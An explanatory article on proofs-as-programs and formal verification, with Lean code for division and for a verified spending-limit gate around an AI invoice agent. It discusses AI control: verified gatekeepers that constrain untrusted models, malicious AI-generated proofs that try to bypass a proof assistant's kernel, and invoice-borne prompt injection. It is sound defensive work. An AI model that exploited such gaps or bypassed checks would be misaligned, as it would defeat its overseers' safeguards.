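# Can proofs-as-programs certify the non-learned parts of AI systems?

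## How a proof can be a program

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a formula in a fixed logic that defines what the program must do. Most of the work described here uses a proof assistant, software in which people or AI systems write formal proofs that a machine checks. The best known are Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean, Agda and Isabelle/HOL. The first three are based on the Curry-Howard correspondence, under which a proof of the right kind is also a program, and checking the proof is the same as checking the program's types.

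How useful this is for AI systems depends on the part of the system. A learned component, such as a language model, gets its behaviour from its trained weights, and nobody has a formula for everything it must do. But a language model in use rarely runs alone. Hand-written code determines which files it may open, which payments go through, when a fallback takes over and whether an answer passes a test. This code can be short, and much of the system's safety can depend on it. It takes a little logic to see whether proof assistants can certify this code while the model itself stays unproved.

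### Propositions as types

In programming, a type is a label for a kind of data. The number 3 has type `Nat`, the natural numbers, and programmers write this as `3 : Nat`. A function that takes a number and returns a number has type `Nat → Nat`. Before a program runs, a type checker rejects any step where the types do not fit, such as dividing a number by a word.

Under the correspondence, a proposition is a type and the terms of that type are its proofs, so `t : p` also means that t is a proof of p. A false proposition is a type with no terms. *Propositions as Types* (Wadler, 2015) goes through the short rules for each logical connective.

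A proof of "p implies q" is a function that takes a proof of p and returns a proof of q. Here is a small theorem in Lean that if p holds, then p still holds when q does too.

```lean
theorem keep_first (p q : Prop) : p → q → p := fun a _ => a
```

The part after `:=` is the proof. It is a function that takes a proof `a` of p, then a proof of q, which it ignores, and returns `a`. A programmer would write the same function to return the first of two numbers. *The formulae-as-types notion of construction* (Howard, 1969) opens with this example. Modus ponens, the rule that lets us conclude q from "p implies q" and p, is an ordinary function call.

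A proof of "p and q" is a pair containing a proof of p and a proof of q. The Lean library defines "and" as a record with two fields, and the function that swaps them, `fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`, proves that "p and q" implies "q and p". A proof of "p or q" is a proof of either one, with a tag to show which. A proof of "not p" is a function that would turn any proof of p into a proof of falsehood.

The correspondence starts to yield useful programs when it covers proofs of existence. A constructive proof that some y has a property is a pair consisting of a particular value and evidence that this value has the property. Howard thought the treatment of existence "a nontrivial question", but he found this pair a natural reading. He also explained that, given a proof that every x has a suitable y, keeping only the value from each pair gives a function φ for which φ(x) is always suitable. A constructive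 proof that every input has a correct output therefore contains a program that finds one.

The word "constructively" matters in that sentence because ordinary mathematics lets a person prove that something exists by showing that its absence leads to a contradiction, and such a proof may contain no value. Ordinary mathematics also accepts the law of excluded middle, "p or not p", for every p. Read as a type, the law would require programs that cannot exist. For example, a proof that every program either halts or doesn't would be a function that takes any program and reports whether it halts, and Church and Turing showed in the 1930s that no such function exists. Intuitionistic logic, which fits the correspondence most directly, leaves the law out. Users of Rocq and Lean can add it back as an axiom, but a program cannot compute a value obtained from the axiom.

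The last ingredient is the dependent type, a type whose definition includes particular values. For example, "pairs (q, r) with 17 = 5q + r and r < 5" is a type that depends on 17 and 5, whereas `Nat` depends on no values. A proof of a "for every a" statement is then a function whose result type depends on its argument a. With dependent types, a specification is a type, and any program of that type meets the specification.

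### Division by repeated subtraction

For every natural number a and every natural number b greater than 0, there are natural numbers q and r with a = bq + r and r < b. Schoolchildren learn this theorem as a procedure for finding q and r.

We fix b and prove the theorem by induction on a. We assume that the theorem holds for every dividend smaller than a and consider two cases.

- If a < b, take q = 0 and r = a. Then bq + r = a, and r < b because a < b.
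- If a ≥ b, then a − b is a natural number, and since b is greater than 0 it is smaller than a. By the assumption there are q′ and r′ with a − b = bq′ + r′ and r′ < b. Adding b to both sides gives a = b(q′ + 1) + r′, so take q = q′ + 1 and r = r′.

Read as instructions, the proof describes division by repeated subtraction. On 17 and 5 it runs like this:

```
17 ≥ 5   subtract 5, leaving 12
12 ≥ 5   subtract 5, leaving 7
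 7 ≥ 5   subtract 5, leaving 2
 2 < 5   return q = 0, r = 2
         add 1 to q for each subtraction: q = 3, r = 2
```

And 17 is indeed 5 · 3 + 2. In Lean the theorem, its proof and the program are one object:

```lean
def divide (a b : Nat) (hb : 0 < b) :
    { p : Nat × Nat // a = b * p.1 + p.2 ∧ p.2 < b } :=
  if h : a < b then
    ⟨(0, a), by simp [h]⟩
  else
    match divide (a - b) b hb with
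    | ⟨(q, r), e, l⟩ => ⟨(q + 1, r), by
        have e' : a - b = b * q + r := e
        have l' : r < b := l
        show a = b * (q + 1) + r ∧ r < b
        rw [Nat.mul_add, Nat.mul_one]
        omega⟩
termination_by a
```

The first two lines are the specification. The expression in braces is the type of pairs of numbers that come with evidence for the formula after the double slash, where `p.1` is the quotient and `p.2` the remainder. The argument `hb` is a proof that b is positive, which a caller must supply to use the function. The next lines handle the two cases of the induction, with a recursive call where the written proof used its assumption about smaller numbers. The parts beginning with `by` only build evidence. They do not affect the answer, and the compiler removes them before the program runs, a step called erasure.

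The last line guards against infinite recursion. If b were 0, subtracting it would leave a unchanged and the function would call itself forever. In an ordinary program that is a nuisance, but a system that treats programs as proofs must rule it out. A function that only calls itself fits any result type, including the type of a false proposition, so a system that accepted it could prove anything. Lean therefore requires a measure that decreases at every recursive call. Here the measure is a itself, and the proof that it decreases uses `hb`. *Well Founded Recursion*, the Lean manual's chapter on such definitions, includes division by subtraction as an example.

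Rocq's *Library Stdlib.Arith.Euclid* contains the same theorem, named `eucl_dev`, and the proof script in an older Coq version of the file splits into the same two cases. In the Rocq manual, Filliâtre and Letouzey translate that proof into the programming language OCaml and use the resulting program to divide 173 by 15, which gives 11 with remainder 8.

The library file also shows that anyone writing a specification must choose which values the program should return and write the type so that it provides them as data. The type of its lemma `quotient` provides q as data but only asserts, using `exists`, that there is a matching remainder. The lemma `modulo` does the reverse. Given 17 and 5, a program extracted from `quotient` returns 3 but no remainder. Lean also separates data from assertions. As the Lean tutorial explains, Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so a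 program cannot recover from a proof the value its author had in mind.

The theorem also does not determine which program one gets. *The Euclidean division*, a lecture note from 2025, proves it by counting up to the dividend one unit at a time. Each step adds 1 to the remainder, unless that would make it equal to the divisor, in which case the remainder returns to 0 and the quotient goes up by 1. Dividing 17 by 5 takes seventeen steps this way, compared with three by subtraction. Both programs meet the specification, which does not mention speed.

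### Why the author of a proof need not be trusted

If proofs are terms, then checking whether t proves p means checking whether t has type p. Suppose a term gives (3, 3) as the quotient and remainder of 17 divided by 5. Its type requires a proof that 17 = 5 · 3 + 3. A type checker can compute that the right-hand side is 18, so it rejects a proof that 18 = 18 where the type requires a proof that 17 = 18. This check requires no understanding of division.

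The kernel is the small program inside a proof assistant that makes the final decision on such questions. It determines the type of each piece of a term, checks that every function receives an argument of the right type, and decides whether two expressions count as the same after computation, as 5 · 3 + 2 and 17 do. It also checks each new type that a user defines. *What is the kernel?*, a chapter of an online guide to Lean's type checking, describes these parts in more detail. The kernel checks theorems and ordinary definitions in the same way, by comparing a term with a type.

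Most of what users see of a proof assistant lies outside the kernel. They seldom write proof terms by hand. Instead, they use tactics, which are commands, such as `omega` in the example above, that search for a proof and assemble the term. A tactic may be enormous and have bugs, but the kernel checks the term it produces, so a faulty tactic wastes the user's time without making a false theorem pass. The Rocq manual calls this arrangement the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, and concludes that people can use complicated third-party plugins without fearing their bugs.

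The validity of a proof also does not depend on who wrote it. A careful mathematician, a brute-force search script and a language model on its thousandth attempt all submit terms, and each proof is valid if its term has the right type. This is a large advantage over code review, where the result depends on how well the reviewer read the code. An untrusted AI system can therefore write the proofs for code that will constrain AI systems, provided people have read the theorem.

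In their manual, the Lean developers distinguish honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or set out to mislead. They put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. Because users can extend Lean, a file can contain code that tries to add results without sending them through the kernel. The developers recommend checking suspect proofs with a separate tool, `comparator`. So we can accept a proof without trusting its author only if the check runs somewhere the author cannot interfere with.

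The kernel has to be correct, and people have found faults in real ones. Keeping it small helps because other people can then write their own versions. The main Lean kernel is written in C++, and independent versions exist in Rust and in Lean itself, so one can be used to check another. According to *What is the kernel?*, writing a kernel takes more than an afternoon, but amateurs can do it.

### From Curry to Coq

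In 1934 the American logician Haskell Curry noticed that the types of certain functions, read as formulas, were always provable statements about implication. The first software built on this observation came more than thirty years later. William Howard extended the observation to "and", "or" and the quantifiers in notes that he circulated privately in 1969 and published in 1980, in a volume honouring Curry. Howard had aimed to interpret intuitionistic mathematics, but he judged his notion of construction "certainly too crude for that".

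De Bruijn reached the correspondence independently. From 1967 he designed Automath, a language for writing whole mathematical theories so that a computer could verify them. It was the first practical system to treat checking a proof as checking a type. The Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf, who drew directly on Howard, wanted a theory that could express all of constructive mathematics. His first version had an axiom that there is a type of all types. Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction from it, and Martin-Löf (1972) thanked him for the paradox in *An Intuitionistic Theory of Types* and dropped the axiom. This matters to anyone who relies on a kernel, because even a flawless implementation of that first theory would have accepted proofs of false statements.

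Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet then developed the Calculus of Constructions, which grew into Coq. In slides for the Lambda Days conference, Wadler dates Coq to 1988 and Agda to 2005. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. One of the project's founding aims was a small kernel that others could reimplement.

### Two gaps

Software can fail people because the program does not do what its specification requires. This is called the specification-implementation gap, and a machine-checked proof closes it for the program as the proof assistant represents it. The proof of `divide` covers every dividend and every positive divisor, including numbers too large to test, while testing can cover only a finite number of cases.

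Software can also meet its specification and still fail people. The world-specification gap is the difference between what the specification requires and what people need to be true in the world, and no proof about the program closes it. Suppose seventeen people need transport in vans that seat five. The program correctly divides 17 by 5 and returns 3, remainder 2, but a dispatcher who then orders three vans leaves two people without a seat.

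Small slips in a formula can be worse than that. Without the condition r < b in the type of `divide`, a program that always returns q = 0 and r = a meets the specification, since a = b · 0 + a, and the kernel will accept a proof of this. Its owner can truthfully call it formally verified division. The Lean developers explain in their manual that the system can establish that somebody has proved a statement, but not that the statement is the one they intended.

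Library definitions can also create a gap between the rule as written and the rule as intended. In Lean, dividing a natural number by 0 gives 0, a convention that saves mathematicians bookkeeping. A rule might require an agent's average daily spending, `total / days`, to be at most 100. On the first day, when `days` is still 0, the average is 0, so any total satisfies the rule. A proof that the software enforces this rule could be fully rigorous and still allow unlimited spending that day.

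Division is still a favourable case, because people agree on what it is and the formula fits on one line. Nobody has a formula for "answer the user's question helpfully" or "summarise this contract accurately", so there is no statement to prove, which is why the line between learned and non-learned parts matters so much.

### Where the line runs in an AI system

Take an assistant that pays an office's invoices.

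```
   invoices
      |
      v
 [ language model ]    LEARNED       no specification
      |  text
      v
 ( parser )            not learned   turns text into payee and amount
      |  proposed payment
      v
 ( gate )              not learned   allows or refuses
      |  allowed payment
      v
 ( bank connection )   not learned   sends the money
      |
      v
   the world
```

The language model reads an invoice and writes a request to pay it. Nothing in the diagram guarantees that it has read the invoice correctly. The other three boxes are ordinary programs, and any of them could come with a proof, but the gate is the natural place to start. It is a function that takes the proposed payment and the record of past ones, and returns either "allow" or "refuse". Its type can require that whenever it returns "allow", the payee is on an approved list and the total stays within a limit.

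Such a theorem begins with "for every proposed payment", much as the division theorem begins with "for every a". It therefore holds even for payments that the model proposes by mistake or because a fraudster hid instructions in an invoice, and proving it requires no facts about the model's weights. The gate will still allow payment of a forged invoice in an approved supplier's name if the amount is within the limit. The theorem also does not cover payments that reach the bank connection without passing through the gate. The arrows in the diagram are claims about how engineers have wired the system together, and a proof about the function inside one box does not establish those claims.

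## Choosing which parts to prove

The payment gate is an obvious candidate for a proof, but an AI system usually contains much more hand-written code. Some of it parses the model's output, some runs the programs the model writes, and some limits the commands that reach machines. Proofs have taken so much work that hardly anyone verifies all of this code, so engineers have to choose which parts to prove, and four tests can help them decide.

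- Is the part close to a pure function? A pure function computes its output from its inputs alone and does nothing else, such as writing a file or sending a message.
- Can somebody write down its specification?
- Does every risky action pass through it?
- Is it small?

The programs in the proofs-as-programs correspondence are pure functions. Given 17 and 5, for example, `divide` returns the same pair every time. A gate that reads the clock and looks up earlier payments in a database can answer two identical requests differently, and a proof about it would need a formal model of the clock and the database. Programmers can often avoid modeling them by having other code fetch the time and the payment record and pass both to the gate as arguments. The proof then covers the gate's decision but not the code that fetches the record, which still has to be right.

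| Part | Close to a pure function? | Specification? | Do risky actions pass through it? | Small? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input parser | Yes | Yes for a fixed format, no for free text | Yes, though it refuses only malformed input | Yes for a simple format |
| Permission gate | Yes, if other code supplies the records | Yes, if the rules are explicit | Yes, if there is no other route | Yes |
| Actuator limit and fallback switch | Yes | Easy for a limit; a safe fallback needs a model of the machine | Yes, if it sits just before the motor | Yes, but proofs about motion are longer |
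| Answer checker | Yes | Only where "right answer" has a definition | Yes, if nobody uses unchecked answers | Often |
| Code interpreter or sandbox | No | Yes, but a long one | Yes, for whatever the model's code does | No |
| Numerical and training code | On paper | In part | No | No |

An actuator limit restricts the commands that a learned controller sends to a motor or a valve. It can be a single line, `min hi (max lo x)`, whose result lies between `lo` and `hi` as long as `lo` is no greater than `hi`. The specification has to include that condition, because with `lo` = 5 and `hi` = 3 the line returns 3 for every command, which is below `lo`. A fallback switch, which hands control to a simple backup controller, may be almost as short, but proving that the backup keeps a car from colliding requires a model of how the car brakes.

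Answer checkers work well when an answer is hard to find but easy to test. If a model reports that 8,633 is 89 times 97, the checker multiplies the two factors and compares the product with 8,633. The checker's specification has to exclude 1 as a factor, or the model can answer every such question with 1 and the number itself. A summary of a contract has no comparable checker, because nobody has formally defined what makes a summary accurate.

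Parsers are easy to overlook. A German invoice may write one thousand euros as "1.000". A parser built for English number formats would read that as one euro. If the gate checks the parsed amount but the bank connection sends the original text, the gate approves a payment of 1 euro and the bank pays 1,000. A proof about the gate would not reveal this mismatch. Engineers can avoid it by sending the bank the same parsed record that the gate approved.

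A sandbox runs code that the model has written and keeps it away from the rest of the computer. It works entirely through side effects on memory, files and network connections, so it is far from a pure function, and proving a sandbox correct from scratch takes a specialist team. Most developers would do better to build on a system that others have already verified.

Numerical code only partly matches the mathematics it resembles. Verification tools often treat a network's weights as real numbers, but the running network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) also points out that ONNX, the usual format for exchanging networks between tools, has no formal semantics. Its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence without a formula.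 Engineers could still prove that training code computes the correct gradients. But flawless training code can produce a harmful model, and no payment or motor command passes through the training code.

The four tests can also make a part look safer to ignore than it is. *How to Solve Secure Program Synthesis*, by Quinn Dougherty and co-authors, considers fully specifying the part of a program that handles credit card data and leaving the user interface to a language model. It warns, however, that anything can turn out to matter for security, including the interface. In the invoice office, a screen that cuts off long payee names could lead a clerk to approve the wrong payment.

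### Should the network be on the list?

Dougherty, a proof engineer who works in Rocq, would put all the proof effort into the non-learned parts. He regards applying formal methods to the network itself as a nonstarter. He also describes a verified part as one imperfect layer of defence among several, like a slice of Swiss cheese. An attacker can still exploit the world-specification gap, or a side channel that the specification doesn't cover, such as the time a computation takes.

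His main evidence against proofs about networks comes from an attempt to make them require less computation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs. The researchers then tried to prove a lower bound on that accuracy with as little computation as possible. Each proof combined a general argument that a calculation on the weights never overestimates a model's accuracy with a record of that calculation for one model. They did not write these proofs in Lean or Rocq, and they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

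The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, which takes roughly 2⁴⁷ operations. It gives the exact accuracy, but each additional number in the input multiplies the work by at least 64.

To do better, the researchers had to work out how the models solve the task, which is called mechanistic interpretability. They found that the models attend exponentially more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. For networks this simple, they could also show that a model gets an input right whenever it gets certain related inputs right, each with at most three distinct numbers. Checking only those related inputs took about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and still certified 95.3% accuracy.

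Reducing the computation further lowered the certified accuracy much more. The researchers replaced exact calculations with their explanation of the model, and assumed the worst about everything the explanation left out. One such proof needed 2²¹ operations, a further 16-fold reduction, and certified an accuracy of 70.2%. Without a method for combining the worst cases more carefully, the figure was 34.9%, and some variants certified almost nothing.

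The researchers traced much of the difficulty to small errors that compound. A model's attention depends on a product of several weight matrices. Approximating the whole product left a small error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error grew by orders of magnitude and the accuracy bound became trivial. The networks they studied had a single layer, compared with dozens in large language models.

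Dougherty concludes that proofs of this kind would take too much computation for any competitive model. The loss of accuracy seems to be a better measure of the problem than the operation count. The number of operations in the 95.3% proof grows with v³k², where v is the number of possible tokens and k is the length of the input. For 100,000 tokens and inputs of length 1,000, that comes to 10²¹ operations, which a large AI company could carry out. But the formula applies only to one-layer networks without several standard components, and nobody has an equally complete explanation of a large language model. The method also needs a formula for scoring the output, and there is no such formula for helpfulness.

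A more favourable reading of *Compact Proofs* is that it also gives researchers a way to grade explanations of a network, because a more faithful explanation allows a tighter bound or a shorter proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for this purpose and cites later papers that build on it.

Small networks are also a different case, because solvers can check some of their properties. ACAS Xu, a system for avoiding aircraft collisions, includes a network with five inputs and five possible pieces of advice. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, its engineers wrote nine properties that the network should have. For example, when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that the way is clear. Such properties are far from a full specification, but a proof about the rest of the aircraft can use them.

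### The case for proving more

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a way to guarantee what happens in the world, not only what a program outputs. It combines a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, with a safety specification that defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails. Without a world model, a theorem can cover the messages a program sends but not whether anyone gets hurt as a result.

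The proposal from Dalrymple and colleagues doesn't require anyone to understand the network. If the verifier can show that an output is acceptable, the guarantee holds however the model arrived at it. They also suggest specifying the whole system when its parts are hard to specify. For example, engineers can define a collision even though nobody can define correct recognition of pedestrians in every possible image. So Dalrymple and colleagues could accept much of Dougherty's advice about the network. The harder disagreement is over whether anyone can write a good enough model of the world.

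Steve Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark have proposed building systems from provably compliant parts, down to the sensors and chips. Omohundro answers the objection that nobody can verify arbitrary software by saying that engineers can design systems to be verifiable from the start. An untrusted AI system could then submit designs along with proofs that the designs meet stated goals.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson answers that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for biology or human behaviour. His example is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to verify that the landing software was free of certain internal bugs. The proof did not guarantee a safe landing or rule out a defective transistor in the computer.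 Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

Dickson thinks the threats that worry people most are too hard to model. In his view, proving that a new virus cannot harm people would take a physical simulation of a human body over years. In 2022, a leading group simulated a single minimal cell for 20 minutes of its life. Even with a good model, somebody would have to measure the starting conditions, and a Google team needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map one millionth of a human brain. Dickson also asks how buyers would know that the machine they bought matches the one in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing fault.

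Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit. They calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound can fall quickly as n grows. With an error rate of one in a thousand, it is only 37% for 1,000 steps.

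A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that he had attacked a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues made. They mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is much narrower than proving arbitrary DNA harmless. The commenter has a point. A synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a list only has to compare strings, not simulate bodies, and it is the same kind of gate as the one in the invoice office. Dickson's question about which machine is on the bench still applies, as does the question of what the list leaves out.

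In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomed the use of AI to write verified software and tools, but said it could not replace work on the safety of AI systems themselves. He thought developers who used it as an alternative to generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

The largest programme in this tradition has since moved towards software. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started Safeguarded AI in 2024, hoping to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then its director, named a formally verified firewall as his leading candidate for a demonstration. By May 2026, as *Safeguarded AI* explains, his successor, Nora Ammann, thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely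 and had made cybersecurity the initial focus. She still plans to extend the work to power grids, transport and medical devices, but for now the programme is largely doing what Dougherty recommends.

### Three ways to connect a proof to a model

Once engineers have a proved core, meaning a non-learned part with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification, they have to connect it to the model. Here f is the model and system(f) is the whole system containing it. Engineers might aim for three kinds of theorem.

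```
(a)  for every f:                Safe(system(f))
(b)  for every f:  Contract(f) → Safe(system(f))
(c)  for every question x and answer y:
                   check(x, y) = accept → Right(x, y)
```

A payment gate is an example of (a), and the checker that multiplies factors is an example of (c). In (b), the contract is a stated property of the learned component, such as the one about approaching aircraft.

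| Theorem | What people must assume | What it guarantees | When the model is retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Holds for every f | Nothing about f, but every risky action must pass through the core | No action breaks the stated rule | The proof still holds. The core may refuse more or fewer requests |
| (b) Holds if f meets a contract | f meets the contract, and the model of its surroundings is accurate | The whole system has the stated property | The proof about the rest still holds, but somebody must check the new f against the contract |
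| (c) Accepts only right answers | Nothing about f, but people must act only on accepted answers | Every accepted answer meets the definition of "right" | The proof still holds. The checker may accept more or fewer answers |

Theorems of type (a) and (c) still hold after the model is retrained because they don't depend on its weights. However, they guarantee little about usefulness. A gate that refuses every payment satisfies (a), and a checker that rejects every answer satisfies (c). An engineer can rule out such a gate by also proving that the gate allows every payment that meets the rules, but no theorem about a checker can make the model find right answers.

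Contracts can support stronger guarantees, because a system that only filters a controller's commands may have no safe command to choose from. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, divides a proof of type (b) into three lemmas:

- The trained network f has some property, stated in terms of the numbers it receives and returns.
- Any network with this property behaves acceptably once the surrounding code has converted metres and seconds into those numbers and converted the results back.
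- Any component that behaves acceptably makes the whole program safe.

Only the lemma about f depends on the weights, so engineers have to prove only that lemma again after retraining. They usually give it to a specialised solver and prove the last lemma in a proof assistant. The language Vehicle connects the two tools.

The solvers are large programs with bugs, so (c) is useful here too. Komendantskaya describes how the solver Marabou can produce a certificate along with its answer. The certificate is evidence that a much simpler program can check. Desmartin and colleagues wrote such a checker and proved it correct, so users no longer have to trust the solver when the checker accepts its certificate.

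### What a proof costs

The best-known example of a verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 10,000 lines of C code. (This kind of kernel is the core of an operating system and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) The research group Trustworthy Systems developed seL4 and wrote 200,000 lines of proof by hand in Isabelle. The group puts the whole project, including design and implementation, at about 25 person-years, and the usual figure for the verification alone is about 20. Much of this went into new research and tools, and the group estimated that a second attempt would take less than 10 person-years in total.

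At 20 person-years per 10,000 lines, proving a 200-line gate would take about five person-months. That estimate is probably too high, because a pure function is easier to reason about than an operating system, but it explains why size became one of the tests.

A finished proof can also serve many projects. Ammann reports that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a manned helicopter, in a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In his newsletter *Can We Secure AI with Formal Methods* (2026), Dougherty describes muInference, a minimal system for running a model on seL4. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) recommends formal methods, strict partitioning and one-way data links for data centres that must protect models from hostile states.

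AI provers have sharply reduced the human work needed for new proofs. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, AI models translated the 1,276 statements of a Rocq textbook into Lean and proved the translations faithful. The models handled 97% of the statements on their own. People solved six very hard ones in about two person-days, and the models then finished the rest. The company estimates that the whole job would have taken people two years and nine months. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced machine-checked security proofs for 123 open-source libraries.

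When proofs take less work, larger parts become practical to prove, and more teams can verify parts such as sandboxes. Easier proofs don't close a second route to the bank that goes around the proven part, and somebody still has to decide to use them. In early 2026, Dougherty assumed by default that nobody would apply these gains to AI security, and he invited readers to prove him wrong.

The specification also becomes a larger share of the work. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and their assumptions as AI systems produce more of the proofs, and wants better tools for examining them. Theorem Labs could derive its specifications from the Rocq source, which already defined what each Lean translation had to mean. An office that wants to limit an agent's spending has no such source, so somebody has to write the rule as a formula.

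## Writing the specification and the proof: a spending limit for an agent

The office gives its invoice assistant a budget of 500 euros and wants a guarantee that it never spends more. A gate that enforces this limit and the proof that it does so take fewer than thirty lines of Lean.

### The program

```lean
structure State where
  budget : Int
  spent  : Int

def step (s : State) (amount : Int) : State :=
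  if s.spent + amount ≤ s.budget then
    { s with spent := s.spent + amount }
  else
    s

def run (model : State → Int) : Nat → State → State
  | 0,     s => s
  | n + 1, s => run model n (step s (model s))
```

`State` is a record of two integers, the budget and the amount spent so far. The gate, `step`, takes the current state and a proposed payment and returns the next state. If the payment fits within the remaining budget, `{ s with spent := s.spent + amount }` makes a copy of `s` with the new total, which stands for paying. Otherwise `step` returns `s` unchanged, which stands for refusing.

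The language model appears only as `model`, an argument of type `State → Int`. It can be any function that takes a state and proposes an amount, however bad its proposals are. `run` gives the model a number of turns. With no turns left, it returns the state. With n + 1 turns left, it gets an amount from the model, passes it to `step`, and continues from the new state with n turns.

### The proof

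It helps to prove the rule for a single payment first.

```lean
theorem step_safe (s : State) (amount : Int)
    (h : s.spent ≤ s.budget) :
    (step s amount).spent ≤ (step s amount).budget := by
  unfold step
  split
  · assumption
  · exact h
```

The argument `h` is a proof that the state is within budget before the payment. The third line is the conclusion, that the state is still within budget afterwards. `unfold step` replaces the name `step` with its definition, which exposes the `if`, and `split` makes a separate goal for each branch. In the paying branch, Lean needs a proof that `s.spent + amount ≤ s.budget`. This is the condition that `step` tested, so `assumption` finds it among the known facts. In the refusing branch the state has not changed, so `h` is the proof.

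The proof is this easy because the program tests the exact formula that the theorem requires. If `step` instead compared `amount` with `s.budget - s.spent`, the test would differ in form from that formula. The tactic `grind` could then derive the formula from the test, since it includes a solver that Lean's documentation describes as complete for linear integer arithmetic.

The theorem for any number of payments follows by induction.

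```lean
theorem run_safe (model : State → Int) (n : Nat) (s : State)
    (h : s.spent ≤ s.budget) :
    (run model n s).spent ≤ (run model n s).budget := by
  induction n generalizing s with
  | zero => exact h
  | succ n ih =>
    exact ih (step s (model s)) (step_safe s (model s) h)
```

With zero turns, `run` returns the starting state, which `h` proves is within budget. For n + 1 turns, `ih` is the induction hypothesis that the theorem holds for n turns. The last line applies `ih` to the state after one step, and `step_safe` proves that this state is within budget. `generalizing s` makes `ih` cover every starting state. Without it, `ih` would cover only the original `s`, and the last line would fail because a payment can change the total.

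The Lean textbook explains that the `induction` tactic automatically builds a recursive function. Here that function is the proof. Like `run`, it makes one recursive call per turn, but it computes evidence about the state rather than the state itself.

`run` unrealistically treats the agent as a function of the state alone. A refusal leaves the state unchanged, so such an agent would then propose the same payment forever. A language model also reads new invoices and chooses its words partly at random. But whatever it does in a day, its proposals form a list, and a second induction covers every list.

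```lean
theorem list_safe (amounts : List Int) (s : State)
    (h : s.spent ≤ s.budget) :
    (amounts.foldl step s).spent ≤ (amounts.foldl step s).budget := by
  induction amounts generalizing s with
  | nil => exact h
  | cons a rest ih => exact ih (step s a) (step_safe s a h)

#eval (List.foldl step { budget := 500, spent := 0 } [200, 250, 100]).spent
```

`foldl` applies `step` to each amount in turn. `nil` is the empty list, and `cons a rest` is a list that starts with `a`. The `#eval` command runs the program and prints 450:

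```
propose 200      0 + 200 = 200 ≤ 500    pay,    spent 200
propose 250    200 + 250 = 450 ≤ 500    pay,    spent 450
propose 100    450 + 100 = 550 > 500    refuse, spent 450
```

Lean checks the theorems once, before the gate goes into use, and after that only the comparison runs. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a different design for financial agents, in which Lean must prove each action compliant before it goes ahead. For a spending limit, though, proving that 450 + 100 ≤ 500 amounts to evaluating the comparison in `step`. To show that the design is fast enough, Rashie cites a figure of 5 microseconds from Amazon's access-control language Cedar. That figure is the time to run a Lean program on a request, which is closer to what `step` does than to proving a new theorem.

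### How 750 euros leave a budget of 500

Suppliers sometimes send credit notes, which are invoices with a negative amount, for example after a customer returns goods. The gate accepts them because `Int` includes negative numbers. Suppose the office has already spent 450 euros, and a fraudster sends a credit note for 300 euros but never sends the money.

```
propose −300   450 − 300 = 150 ≤ 500    allow,  spent 150
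propose  300   150 + 300 = 450 ≤ 500    pay,    spent 450
```

The office has now paid out 200 + 250 + 300 = 750 euros. `list_safe` is still true, because `spent` is 450. The fraudster can repeat the two proposals and collect another 300 euros each time.

The theorem limits a number in a record, and with negative amounts that number no longer tracks the money that has left the bank. The program still meets its specification, so this failure is an example of the world-specification gap. Trying to prove a limit on the sum of all positive payments would have exposed the problem, because that theorem is false for this gate and can't be proved.

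We can fix this by replacing `Int` with `Nat`, the natural numbers, in the amounts and the state. All three proofs still work unchanged. A payment of −300 is now a type error, and `spent` can never decrease.

The parser may still read "−300" on a credit note, and somebody has to decide how to convert it to a natural number. In Lean, `Int.toNat` turns every negative number into 0, so the gate would approve a payment of 0 and the credit note would be lost without an error. `Int.toNat?` returns `none` for a negative number, so the surrounding code can refuse it and pass it to a person.

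Subtraction on `Nat` can also cause mistakes. Lean's *Natural numbers* explains that it stops at zero, so 5 − 10 is 0. A programmer might write the test in `step` as `0 ≤ s.budget - (s.spent + amount)` to check that spending stays within the budget. This is always true for natural numbers, so the gate would allow everything. Lean would reject this gate because `step_safe` would no longer have a proof. But if the same mistake were in the theorem, as `0 ≤ budget - spent`, every gate would satisfy it and Lean would accept the proof.

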